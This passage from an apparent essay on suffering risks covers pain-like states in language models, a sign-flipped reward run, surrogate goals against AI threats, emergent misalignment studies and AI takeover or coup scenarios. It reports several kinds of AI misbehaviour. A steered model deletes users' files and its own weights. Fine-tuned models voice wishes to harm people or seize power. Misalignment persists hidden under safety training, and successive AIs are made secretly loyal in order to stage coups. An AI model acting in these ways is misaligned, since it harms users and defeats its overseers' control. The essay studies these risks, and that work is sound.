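All this assumes that we could recognise a suffering worker. The simpler the systems that can suffer, the more of them an AI is likely to create by accident. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, an AI could easily build workers without one. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen has a much broader theory. As *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes it, suffering is the frustration of failing to reach a goal because of limited resources, so almost any worker that pursues goals might suffer.

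Tomasik takes a still broader view, seeing no sharp line between humans and simpler systems. He thinks that avoiding all suffering in simple processes might be impossible without giving up computation altogether. But he is undecided about how much such processes matter, and it is hard to count their successes and failures. Suppose 20 programs write to the same part of a disk, one after another. If each program's goal is to keep its own data there, 19 fail, but if the goal is only for the disk to hold some data, all 20 succeed.

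If very simple processes can suffer, a human future could contain a great deal of suffering, just as a future after an AI takeover could. Tomasik points out that a utopia of simulated people might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories, because human brains have so many sophisticated parts. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering, leaving happiness aside. Caring about simple processes might therefore make extinction look better without making takeover look worse than human control.

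At the other extreme, computers may be unable to suffer. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, almost all work in the field assumes computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If consciousness instead requires living tissue, only experiments on living creatures remain of the four sources.

### Pain-like states in today's models

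Researchers can test whether an AI has internal states that affect its behaviour the way pain affects an animal's, but no experiment can yet show whether the AI feels anything.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, studied 25 language models that anyone can download. They compared each model's internal activity when it read sentences about pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with its activity when it read about fear, anger, bad news and harmless sensations. In every model, a pattern of activity distinguished pain from the rest. This pattern was 0.43 standard deviations stronger than a model's average when a user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it, and 0.60 weaker than average when users described their own suffering.

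The researchers then added the pattern to one of the larger models and offered it two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model chose to delete them 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the researchers added a random pattern of the same strength and never when they added nothing. With the original pattern added, it was just as likely to delete its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

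But the model didn't try to escape the state. When one button promised to relieve its pain and the other did nothing, it chose relief 56 percent of the time with the pattern and 86 percent without it. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52 percent of prompts. This looks more like disrupted judgement than an attempt to end something unpleasant. It also fits badly with the argument about workers, because an AI would want to remove a state that made its workers destroy things.

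Berg and Kaiser (2026) report a result that comes closer to supporting the argument in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had seven models describe visits to two "zones" with meaningless names. While a model reread its descriptions of one zone, the researchers added a pattern associated with good or bad feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, yet five of the seven models clearly favoured zones linked to the good pattern over those linked to the bad one.

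In a further test, one model could change its own internal state. It regularly removed the bad pattern, and did so more often when the pattern was stronger. It removed random patterns less often, and it showed no tendency to give itself the good pattern.

Berg and Kaiser traced the training of one model family. The link between these hidden states and choice was almost absent at first, and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. So training can lead good and bad states to guide behaviour, even if nobody planned it. But the effect was about as large when the descriptions were of somebody else's visit, so the models may have learned that a zone was bad without having felt bad there.

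Other results also suggest that these states go beyond what models say. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that the topics models say they like often predict what they choose when the choice has a drawback. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that different measures of a model's apparent well-being agree more as models get larger, and that models try to end bad experiences when they can. It adds that today's systems aren't necessarily conscious.

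What models say about themselves is much weaker evidence. Before the button experiment, the same model denied having feelings in all eight answers about its own state. After Tagliabue and colleagues trained it to stop giving automatic denials, it denied having feelings in none of eight. An AI's workers might similarly fail to report their suffering, or report suffering they didn't have.

These experiments make it more plausible that an AI could inherit workers with states that function partly like pain. They don't show that the states feel like anything, and they provide little evidence about subsystems that a superintelligence might design for itself.

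### How much suffering would that be?

Even a very small share of the reachable universe could contain an enormous amount of suffering. Suppose that an AI's workers and simulations suffer for one billionth of the 10^34 years of life that the universe could support:

10^34 × 10^−9 = 10^25 years of suffering

If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, humans have lived 3 × 10^12 years in total. The AI would cause about three trillion times that many years of suffering.

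Animals make the comparison less clear. If ten trillion vertebrates, mostly fish, have been alive at any one time for 500 million years, they have lived 5 × 10^21 years in total, and the 10^25 years lived by the AI's victims would still be 2,000 times as much. But if ten quintillion insects have been alive at any one time for 400 million years, they have lived 4 × 10^27 years, which is 400 times the victims' total. Someone who thought insects spent most of that time in severe suffering might not count the AI's 10^25 years as an s-risk, because an s-risk has to exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.

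Suppose the future humanity lost would have contained 10^34 happy years, and that such a future is worth 1 and an empty universe 0. If a year of suffering is as bad as a happy year is good, and the AI creates nothing else good or bad, a takeover that causes the same 10^25 years of suffering is worth −0.000000001. It is only slightly worse than extinction, because the lost happiness matters a billion times as much as the suffering.

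| Share of the 10^34 years spent suffering | Years of suffering | Multiple of all human life so far | Value of the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 10^25 | 3 trillion | −0.000000001 |
| One millionth | 10^28 | 3 quadrillion | −0.000001 |
| 1 percent | 10^32 | 30 quintillion | −0.01 |
| 10 percent | 10^33 | 300 quintillion | −0.1 |

The results differ so much because all human life so far is only about 3 × 10^−22 of what the universe could hold. An outcome can be trillions of times larger than our history and still be a tiny part of the possible future.

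The last column assumes that value is linear and that suffering counts for no more than happiness. On the view that value has a ceiling but no floor, suffering in even one billionth of the reachable universe would make the takeover appalling, because that fraction contains about ten trillion stars.

Digital minds would make all the totals larger. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If so, those minds could experience 10^25 years of suffering in a single year. But a good future could include digital minds too, so the suffering might still be a tiny fraction of the happiness that humanity had lost.

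The share of resources that goes into suffering depends partly on what the AI wants. Paperclips don't feel anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI making simple objects would use most of its matter and energy for the kind of thinking that might be conscious. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would turn nearly everything into computers. The value of that future would be close to zero or far below it, depending on whether the programs doing the arithmetic could suffer.

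## How could an AI come to aim at what people most fear?

An AI that doesn't care about suffering would cause only as much of it as its work happened to involve, but one that wanted people to suffer would use every star to make them suffer and keep looking for worse ways to do it. Soares gave almost no probability to this "strong dystopia".

Hardly any goals would lead an AI to aim at what people most fear. An AI maximizing the number of titanium cubes would kill people for their atoms, and one minimizing the number of cubes would have no reason to torment people either. To aim at torment, an AI would need a goal that refers to minds like ours and to what they find unbearable. Yudkowsky argues in his Arbital article on hyperexistential risk that most simple goals would therefore lead an AI only to kill us, and that far fewer would lead to fates worse than death.

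An AI could more easily come to aim at what people most fear once developers write down what people value. Let V be a function that scores every possible future according to human values. A complete V might take millions of bits to specify, so nobody would produce it by chance. But once V exists, only a minus sign separates it from −V, which gives its highest score to the future people would hate most. Under Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk, an AI's design should be so far from any design that would aim at such a future that no simple error could turn one into the other.

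Developers can't keep an AI's design far from one that would cause an ordinary catastrophe, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17, whose design is very close to that of a calculator that answers −34. Engineers try to prevent the error, and he thinks this approach may be the best anyone can do about extinction. But developers can keep a design far from the worst outcomes, because those outcomes are a narrow target. They are also so bad that doing this is worthwhile even if they are very unlikely.

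### When the sign is wrong

In Yudkowsky's example, a cosmic ray strikes the AI's memory and turns V into −V. Tomasik, in an essay on near misses for Reducing Suffering, calls this SignFlip and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, so he worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016, for example, an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The man who replied meant to type "illegitimate" but called it "a legitimate email", which let hackers into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

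OpenAI once made a mistake of this kind in training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, taught versions of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as "positive and happy". Human labellers saw four continuations and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model r to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text with a high predicted reward. A model that pursues such a score without restraint ends up writing gibberish, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

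R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage and y the continuation. π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to that continuation, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two errors together left the penalty working as intended. In effect, the run maximised

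−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

so the model kept to natural language while it pursued the opposite of what the labellers liked. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

The harm was trivial, since the model wrote only a sentence or so at a time and couldn't act on anything, and the error was easy to recognise and fix. But unlike a broken goal, the reversed goal left the model as fluent as before. A sign error would be far more dangerous in an AI that people could no longer switch off by the time they noticed it.

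### A harmless thing to hate

Yudkowsky considers an apparently obvious remedy, which is to give the AI the goal

U = V + W

where W makes some harmless event count as the worst thing that could happen. His event is a piece of paper bearing a particular long number, which he gets by putting the word "Nopenopenope" through a standard scrambling function and adding 17. Nobody would write that number by accident.

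Suppose, with invented values, that the AI can use each star in one of three ways:

| Use of the star | V | W | U | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Torment | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper with the number on it | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

An AI that maximises U fills the universe with happy lives, just as it would without W. If the sign of U flips, the AI maximises −U and covers the universe with paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to blackmail the AI would threaten to print the number rather than to hurt people.

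The difficulty is that a capable AI could rewrite its goals or build a successor with different ones, and it would judge the change by U. Let ε be the chance that the successor's sign flips. The expected values per star are then:

| Successor's goal | Judged by U | Judged by V |
|---|---|---|
| V + W | (1 − ε) − 10ε | 1 − ε |
| V alone | (1 − ε) − ε | (1 − ε) − ε |

Dropping W gains 9ε by the AI's standard and loses ε by ours. The paper could fill the universe only because W singles it out, so the AI would leave W out of its successor, which would remove the protection. Yudkowsky calls this defect a lack of reflective consistency, meaning that an agent with the goal would choose to change it.

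In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that the AI might instead swap the decoy for another one. With the values above, that would suit the AI even better, because a reversed successor would then fill the universe with something that neither V nor W counts as bad. People would still be safe, but the successor would have the same reason to swap again. Baumann thinks an AI could avoid this by valuing its current goals for their own sake, though he admits it isn't clear how to build this in without also blocking useful changes.

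Yudkowsky's revised patch uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The AI then has a reason to keep W, since a successor without it would let the event happen. W has to matter so little in normal operation that the AI can prevent the event using few resources and then pursue V. This is hard to balance, because W must still outweigh torment if the sign flips. The AI will keep W only if preventing these events is worth more to it than the 9ε per star it would gain by dropping W.

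Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has suggested a function with no decoy. It scores one excellent future 1, a different excellent future −1, and every other outcome 0. A reversed AI would aim for the other excellent future. But someone would have to describe both futures precisely, and an AI that could reach neither would be indifferent between torment and a merely good outcome.

### Leaving the worst outcomes out

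Yudkowsky's deeper proposal is never to give an early AI a full account of human values. The AI would instead do limited tasks and avoid every effect on the world that its operators haven't approved. It would avoid terrible effects because it avoids effects in general. Its goal wouldn't contain enough information to work out which futures are worse than death, so reversing the goal, even after deleting part of it, wouldn't direct the AI toward one.

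A reader of the Arbital article objects that learning what people value always reveals what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, a learner has to compare being free of pain with being in pain. OpenAI's reversed run supports the objection. The labellers only picked the best of four continuations, but the reward model also learned from the rejected ones what the labellers liked least.

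Yudkowsky answers that the learner doesn't need to tell the worst outcomes apart. If people give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, a reversed AI would look for any outcome with that label, and killing everyone would be enough. He admits that simple errors might still lead the AI to the rest of V. For example, the labels would show that a broken leg is worse than a headache, and a learner could extend this pattern and infer that extreme pain is worse still, even where the labels stop distinguishing between outcomes.

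The shared label also causes problems when nothing goes wrong. Another reader notes that the AI wouldn't let a severely ill person die even if they begged to, and that it would be indifferent between extinction and something worse.

Language models have made the proposal harder to follow because they are trained on human writing, which includes many descriptions of cruelty. Developers can't realistically keep information about what people fear out of the models, so they can only try to stop it from shaping the models' goals.

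### Is it worse to nearly succeed?

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gets most things right but fails in a way that may be worse than complete failure. SignFlip is the extreme case. In a milder case, which Tomasik calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds slightly abnormal brains, many of which suffer from severe depression or anxiety. There would be far less suffering per star than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. But the result could still be worse than if the AI had learned nothing about human values and made paperclips instead.

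Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0 or 100 percent and the most at some rate in between. Without any alignment research, the risk would be almost zero, because an AI's goals would have nothing to do with minds like ours. With perfect research, it would be zero. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether we have already passed the point where it peaks.

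That alone doesn't make alignment research a bad idea. Suppose it takes ten percentage points of probability away from paperclips, and nine of them go to full success, worth 1, and one to near misses, worth −m. The gain is

0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × m

which is positive unless a near miss is more than nine times as bad as success is good. On a symmetric view, a universe of depressed minds is nowhere near that bad. On a view with no limit to how bad things can get, a universe that maximises −V could be.

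The calculation is less favourable for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth, but a sign flip would add nearly all the rest. On these assumptions, teaching the AI would do more harm than good if the chance of a flip is more than one in a million. Persuading people to care about insects could backfire in the same way, because a reversed AI would then torment insects too. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and hasn't settled on a view, though he suspects that wider concern about suffering helps on balance because it leads more people to study such problems.

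He also doubts that near misses in general are worse than complete failures. An AI with roughly human values might avoid creating minds in unbearable agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate such minds whenever doing so was useful. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned one would.

### Threats and trade

Even an AI that has V exactly right could bring about the worst outcome if others can blackmail it. Suppose it shares the galaxy with a second AI that wants only titanium cubes. The second AI could demand half of the first AI's stars and commit itself to filling a star system with tormented people if the first AI refuses. It has no interest in torment, but it knows the first AI's values and picks the threat most likely to work. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concludes that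 if such threats aren't prevented, the future could easily lose much of its value or even end up "worse than nothing".

A common reply is that capable agents would settle their disputes by trade, because fighting wastes resources. Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same 100 galaxies. A war would destroy 20 of them, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war gives A an average of 0.6 × 80 = 48 galaxies and B an average of 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 galaxies is better for both than war.

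But this assumes they agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 galaxies from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats private information, which can cause such disagreements, as one of three main reasons rational agents might fight. Another is that they may be unable to make binding promises. A weaker AI might attack a rival that is about to become much stronger, because the rival can't guarantee that it will keep to today's agreement. AIs may also make incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives an example in which one AI locks in a demand for 50 percent of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70 percent.

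AIs might solve the first two problems better than humans can. They could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor that carries out their agreement. Clifton gives several reasons this might fail. Early AIs might be able to start a war before they can inspect each other, or might fall behind their rivals if they take time to make themselves transparent. Far-future civilisations might be too complex to check. Transparency also doesn't fully solve the problem of clashing commitments, since each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure.

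The case for trade is good but incomplete. It is a stronger argument against torment than against war, because most wars between AIs would have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that only wants cubes would respond to a threat to its cubes, but not to a threat to torture people. Threats of torture work only against someone who cares about the victims, such as humans or an AI that shares some of their values. This is another way partial success at alignment could be worse than failure.

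An AI might also harm others out of spite, by acting as if it wanted to minimise what they value. Clifton thinks pure spite is quite unlikely, but warns that training could encourage weaker forms of it. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent more than it hurts itself.

### Surrogate goals

A decoy much like W can defend against threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, and Baumann named it a surrogate goal. In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice makes herself care even more about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across than about her own survival, so Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over the money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out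 his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

This works only if the sphere is rare enough that avoiding it doesn't interfere with the rest of Alice's life. Bob also has to believe that she really cares about it, or he will go back to threatening her life. He might combine the two threats to put more pressure on her, so Baumann suggests that Alice should mind larger spheres more than small ones. Bob could then make a stronger threat without threatening to kill her.

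Threatening the sphere should also be about as useful to Bob as threatening death. If it is less useful, he may punish Alice for adopting this goal, and if it is more useful, he will threaten her more often. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive the other finds each threat.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers such changes unusually robust because they make conflict less harmful without shifting power between the sides. But AIs might not adopt them, for example because they have already made binding commitments that rule such changes out. Researchers have built simple surrogate goals into agents based on language models,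 and found that fine-tuning the model or adding code around it worked more precisely than prompting alone.

### Learning to play the villain

The closest thing to a reversed V in recent language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model hostile in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A model they trained on secure code did not.

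The effect is less common than its fame suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 percent on 48 they had chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both attempts. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would find the person, make them beg for their life and shoot them.

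In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers traced the effect to characters that models learn from human writing. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. Answers with hidden flaws fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on them strengthens the malicious character. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Adding the pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single pattern of this kind, called a feature, raised the rate of misaligned answers in ordinary models to as much as 62 percent. Many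 of the web pages most closely linked to these features were stories about villains and domination.

This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry. A model that has learned to play a good character has also learned to play bad ones, and a small change can make it play them. Wang and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning by rewarding models for wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. Each answer earned only a single score, which carries far less information than a full example to copy, so training seems to produce general hostility easily. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and that models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more.

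Still, a hostile answer is weak evidence that a model has a lasting aim of making anyone suffer. Misalignment scores combine many kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count advice to rob a bank as misaligned, and their test questions range from a request for help with a hangover to what the model would do as ruler of the world. An AI that robbed banks or seized power might cause great harm without caring whether anyone suffered. Someone who wants suffering for its own sake will give up other things to get it, and a few violent sentences don't show that a model would do that.

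The hostile character also seems too unstable to have lasting aims. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of one model, each on a different kind of bad advice or code. When asked whether they were more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one, three of the copies chose the misaligned one at least 96 percent of the time. The other three always chose the aligned one, although for two of them, over 90 percent of the test questions drew a harmful answer at least once in ten tries.

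In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o choose the most extreme ratings 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent, and made its answers less consistent. But training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 percent, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the training disrupts a model's normal character rather than installing a coherent evil one.

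The effect is usually easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. Tagade and colleagues cut GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 by training it on ordinary tasks. The original model scored 0.03. Developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, it appeared only after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task.

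More worrying results suggest that a hostile character could survive in a model that seems safe, even if today's versions of that character are confused. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Anthropic experiments in which misalignment arose under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned coding. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research programme on AI that would deliberately create suffering given the opportunity.

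## Is a lasting human tyranny worse than takeover by an AI?

Some human rulers have wanted other people to suffer, and an AI that obeyed such a ruler could make their power permanent. The result would be a stable dystopia, a bad civilisation that survives and that nobody can escape or reform.

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The EA Forum's article on dystopia illustrates this with a society that the blogger Scott Alexander imagined, which has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

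In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and arguably in North Korea. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want the system. Bostrom's example is a technologically advanced society made up entirely of machines that might insist their lives were worth living but would have no conscious experiences.

The machine society scores zero if only conscious beings can have good or bad lives, and the society of electric shocks probably scores below zero. Enforced dystopias could score almost anywhere above or below zero. If a ruler permanently gave everyone the life of today's most privileged people, someone who wants the greatest total happiness might call that a dystopia because so much more was possible, but it would still be far better than an empty universe. A lasting tyranny would usually begin as an enforced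 dystopia, though a ruler with advanced technology might alter people until they wanted to live that way.

### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether the worst governments of the twentieth century were bound to be brief. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years before its military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. If totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature, it poses little threat to the long-term future, but if the world was lucky, later rulers could learn from these failures.

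Caplan thinks the main problem for such regimes is succession, because a founder's heirs may not share the founder's beliefs. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those ideas out without this danger. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

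He later estimated on Econlib (2008) a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent.

Popular revolt has brought down many governments, but not the most extreme ones. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. North Korea's regime has held power since 1948. So of the three usual causes of a tyranny's end, only the ruler's death and outside rivals apply in the worst cases.

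### How AI could keep a ruler in power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence, and that a single person might then seize a country, even an established democracy. They describe three routes:

1. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
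2. The chief executive of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AIs and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army buys robots that pass its security tests and later stage a coup.
3. A few insiders keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military systems.

A plotter might not need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the fight.

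After a coup, strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped, leaving no inner circle to plot against the regime. Rivals abroad might not last either. If AIs speed up AI research, the leading country could gain enough of an advantage for a ruler who had seized power there to control the rest of the world.

The remaining obstacle to a lasting tyranny is that rulers die. Clare suggests that a regime could build its ideology into a lasting AI system, which would never need an heir. Rulers might also try to live forever, by extending their lives or having a computer run a copy of their brain. Prospect reports that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have exchanged tips on attaining immortality, and that Putin suggested organ transplants.

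In 2022 Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital copying is what makes this possible. Suppose that a regime keeps 11 copies of its founding goals and once a year corrects any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent one in a million chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that six or more fail together is about

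462 × (10^−6)^6 ≈ 5 × 10^−34

where 462 is the number of ways to pick six copies out of 11. Over a trillion years, the chance would still be only about 5 × 10^−22. A flaw that affected every copy at once would be much more dangerous, and perfectly preserved goals might not say what to do in a situation that the founder never imagined. But a human dynasty has nothing remotely as reliable.

Using AI to seize power would also be risky for the plotter, who would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily have people oversee them. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves. Some attempts at human takeover would therefore end as AI takeovers.

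### Why an AI ruler might be better

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson leans towards thinking that takeover by an AI would be less bad. He argues that evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and that people still often gain by behaving badly when nobody is looking. Developers, by contrast, reward AIs for being kind and honest, and can monitor their behaviour far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson also finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people are.

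He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be very competent, and so less likely than a human ruler to blunder into a disastrous exchange of threats with another power. But a ruler who took an AI's advice could also avoid that mistake.

But we should compare the humans and AIs that would seize power, rather than typical ones, because most people would never seize the world and most AIs might not either. Davidson draws two curves above a line that runs from evil to saintly. The curve for humans is tall and narrow, since we know roughly how much people's values vary. The curve for AIs is centred closer to the saintly end, but it is low and wide because we know so little about what future AIs will value. Only those with values worse than a threshold towards the evil end seize power. The human curve has a short tail beyond that threshold, while the AI curve continues much further.

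This can reverse the comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both curves are bell-shaped, with higher scores for better values and the threshold at −1.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below the threshold | Average score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

AIs have better values than humans on average, but the opposite is true of AIs and humans that seize power. An AI's takeover is evidence that its training went wrong, so we should think less of its values than we did before.

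Davidson then points out that this picture overstates the selection effect. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on what it ultimately wants than on whether it respects the law, other people's freedom and human control. A very kind AI might take over to do good. Training an AI to accept human control could fail for reasons that don't apply to training it to have good values, so a takeover would be strong evidence that the first kind of training had failed but only moderate evidence that the second had.

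How much this helps depends on how closely the two traits go together. If the same quarter of AIs seize power because they lack respect for human control, and ρ is the correlation between that respect and good values, the average score of the AIs that take over is

1 − 3.8 × ρ

AIs that seize power score −2.8 on average if the correlation is perfect, as before, and 1 if there is no correlation, because takeover is then no evidence about an AI's values. If the correlation is below about two thirds, these AIs are better on average than the humans who seize power, whose average score is −1.5.

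Among humans, too, the struggle for power may select strongly for bad traits. Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and he thinks people are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan similarly thinks revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in their cause. He calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got a pragmatist like Deng Xiaoping after Mao.

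Ranking values on a single line from evil to saintly also hides the difference between a worthless future and one that is worse than nothing. An AI that wants only titanium cubes and a human who enjoys torture both have terrible values, but the AI would leave the universe worth nothing, while the human might leave it worth much less than nothing. If the worst AIs are mostly like the first and some of the worst humans are like the second, AIs could have worse values on average and still do less harm.

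### What would a secure ruler do?

One argument for preferring a human ruler rests on what people are known to like. Davidson grants that most people want happiness, love, games and friendship, even if some also want awful things. In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people. A ruler who wants unconditional love, or wants everyone to cower, needs other people to exist. As long as they do, things might improve, which extinction would make impossible.

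Another reader doubted that a ruler with absolute power would need people for company. AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive companions, and a dictator who was indifferent to everyone else might replace them all. Past conquerors depended on their supporters, so they treated at least those people well. A human ruler's desire for company is therefore a reason to expect some conscious life only if the ruler insists on humans or the AI companions are conscious.

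Security might make a ruler kinder. Davidson suggests that ambitious people often harm others to gain power or wealth, and someone who already had the whole world and unlimited material comfort would have less reason to. History gives this limited support. Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, but that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with robot workers would no longer need servants and so would have less reason for such brutality, though one who wanted everyone to share the same faith would still have a motive for it.

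Even a nasty ruler might not care what happened in distant galaxies. One reader of Davidson's note pictured a universe that is bad wherever the dictator can see it, somewhat better within easy communication range, and pretty good everywhere else. In that case, almost all of the cosmic endowment could still go well. But someone would have to settle those galaxies, and the ruler would have to let them live as they liked. Another reader replied that many people hold strong and sometimes ugly views about how everyone ought to live. A ruler who wanted only to survive might instead send probes to turn all the matter within reach into stores of energy. Those galaxies would then be free of suffering but empty, and so about as valuable as if a paperclip maximiser had taken them.

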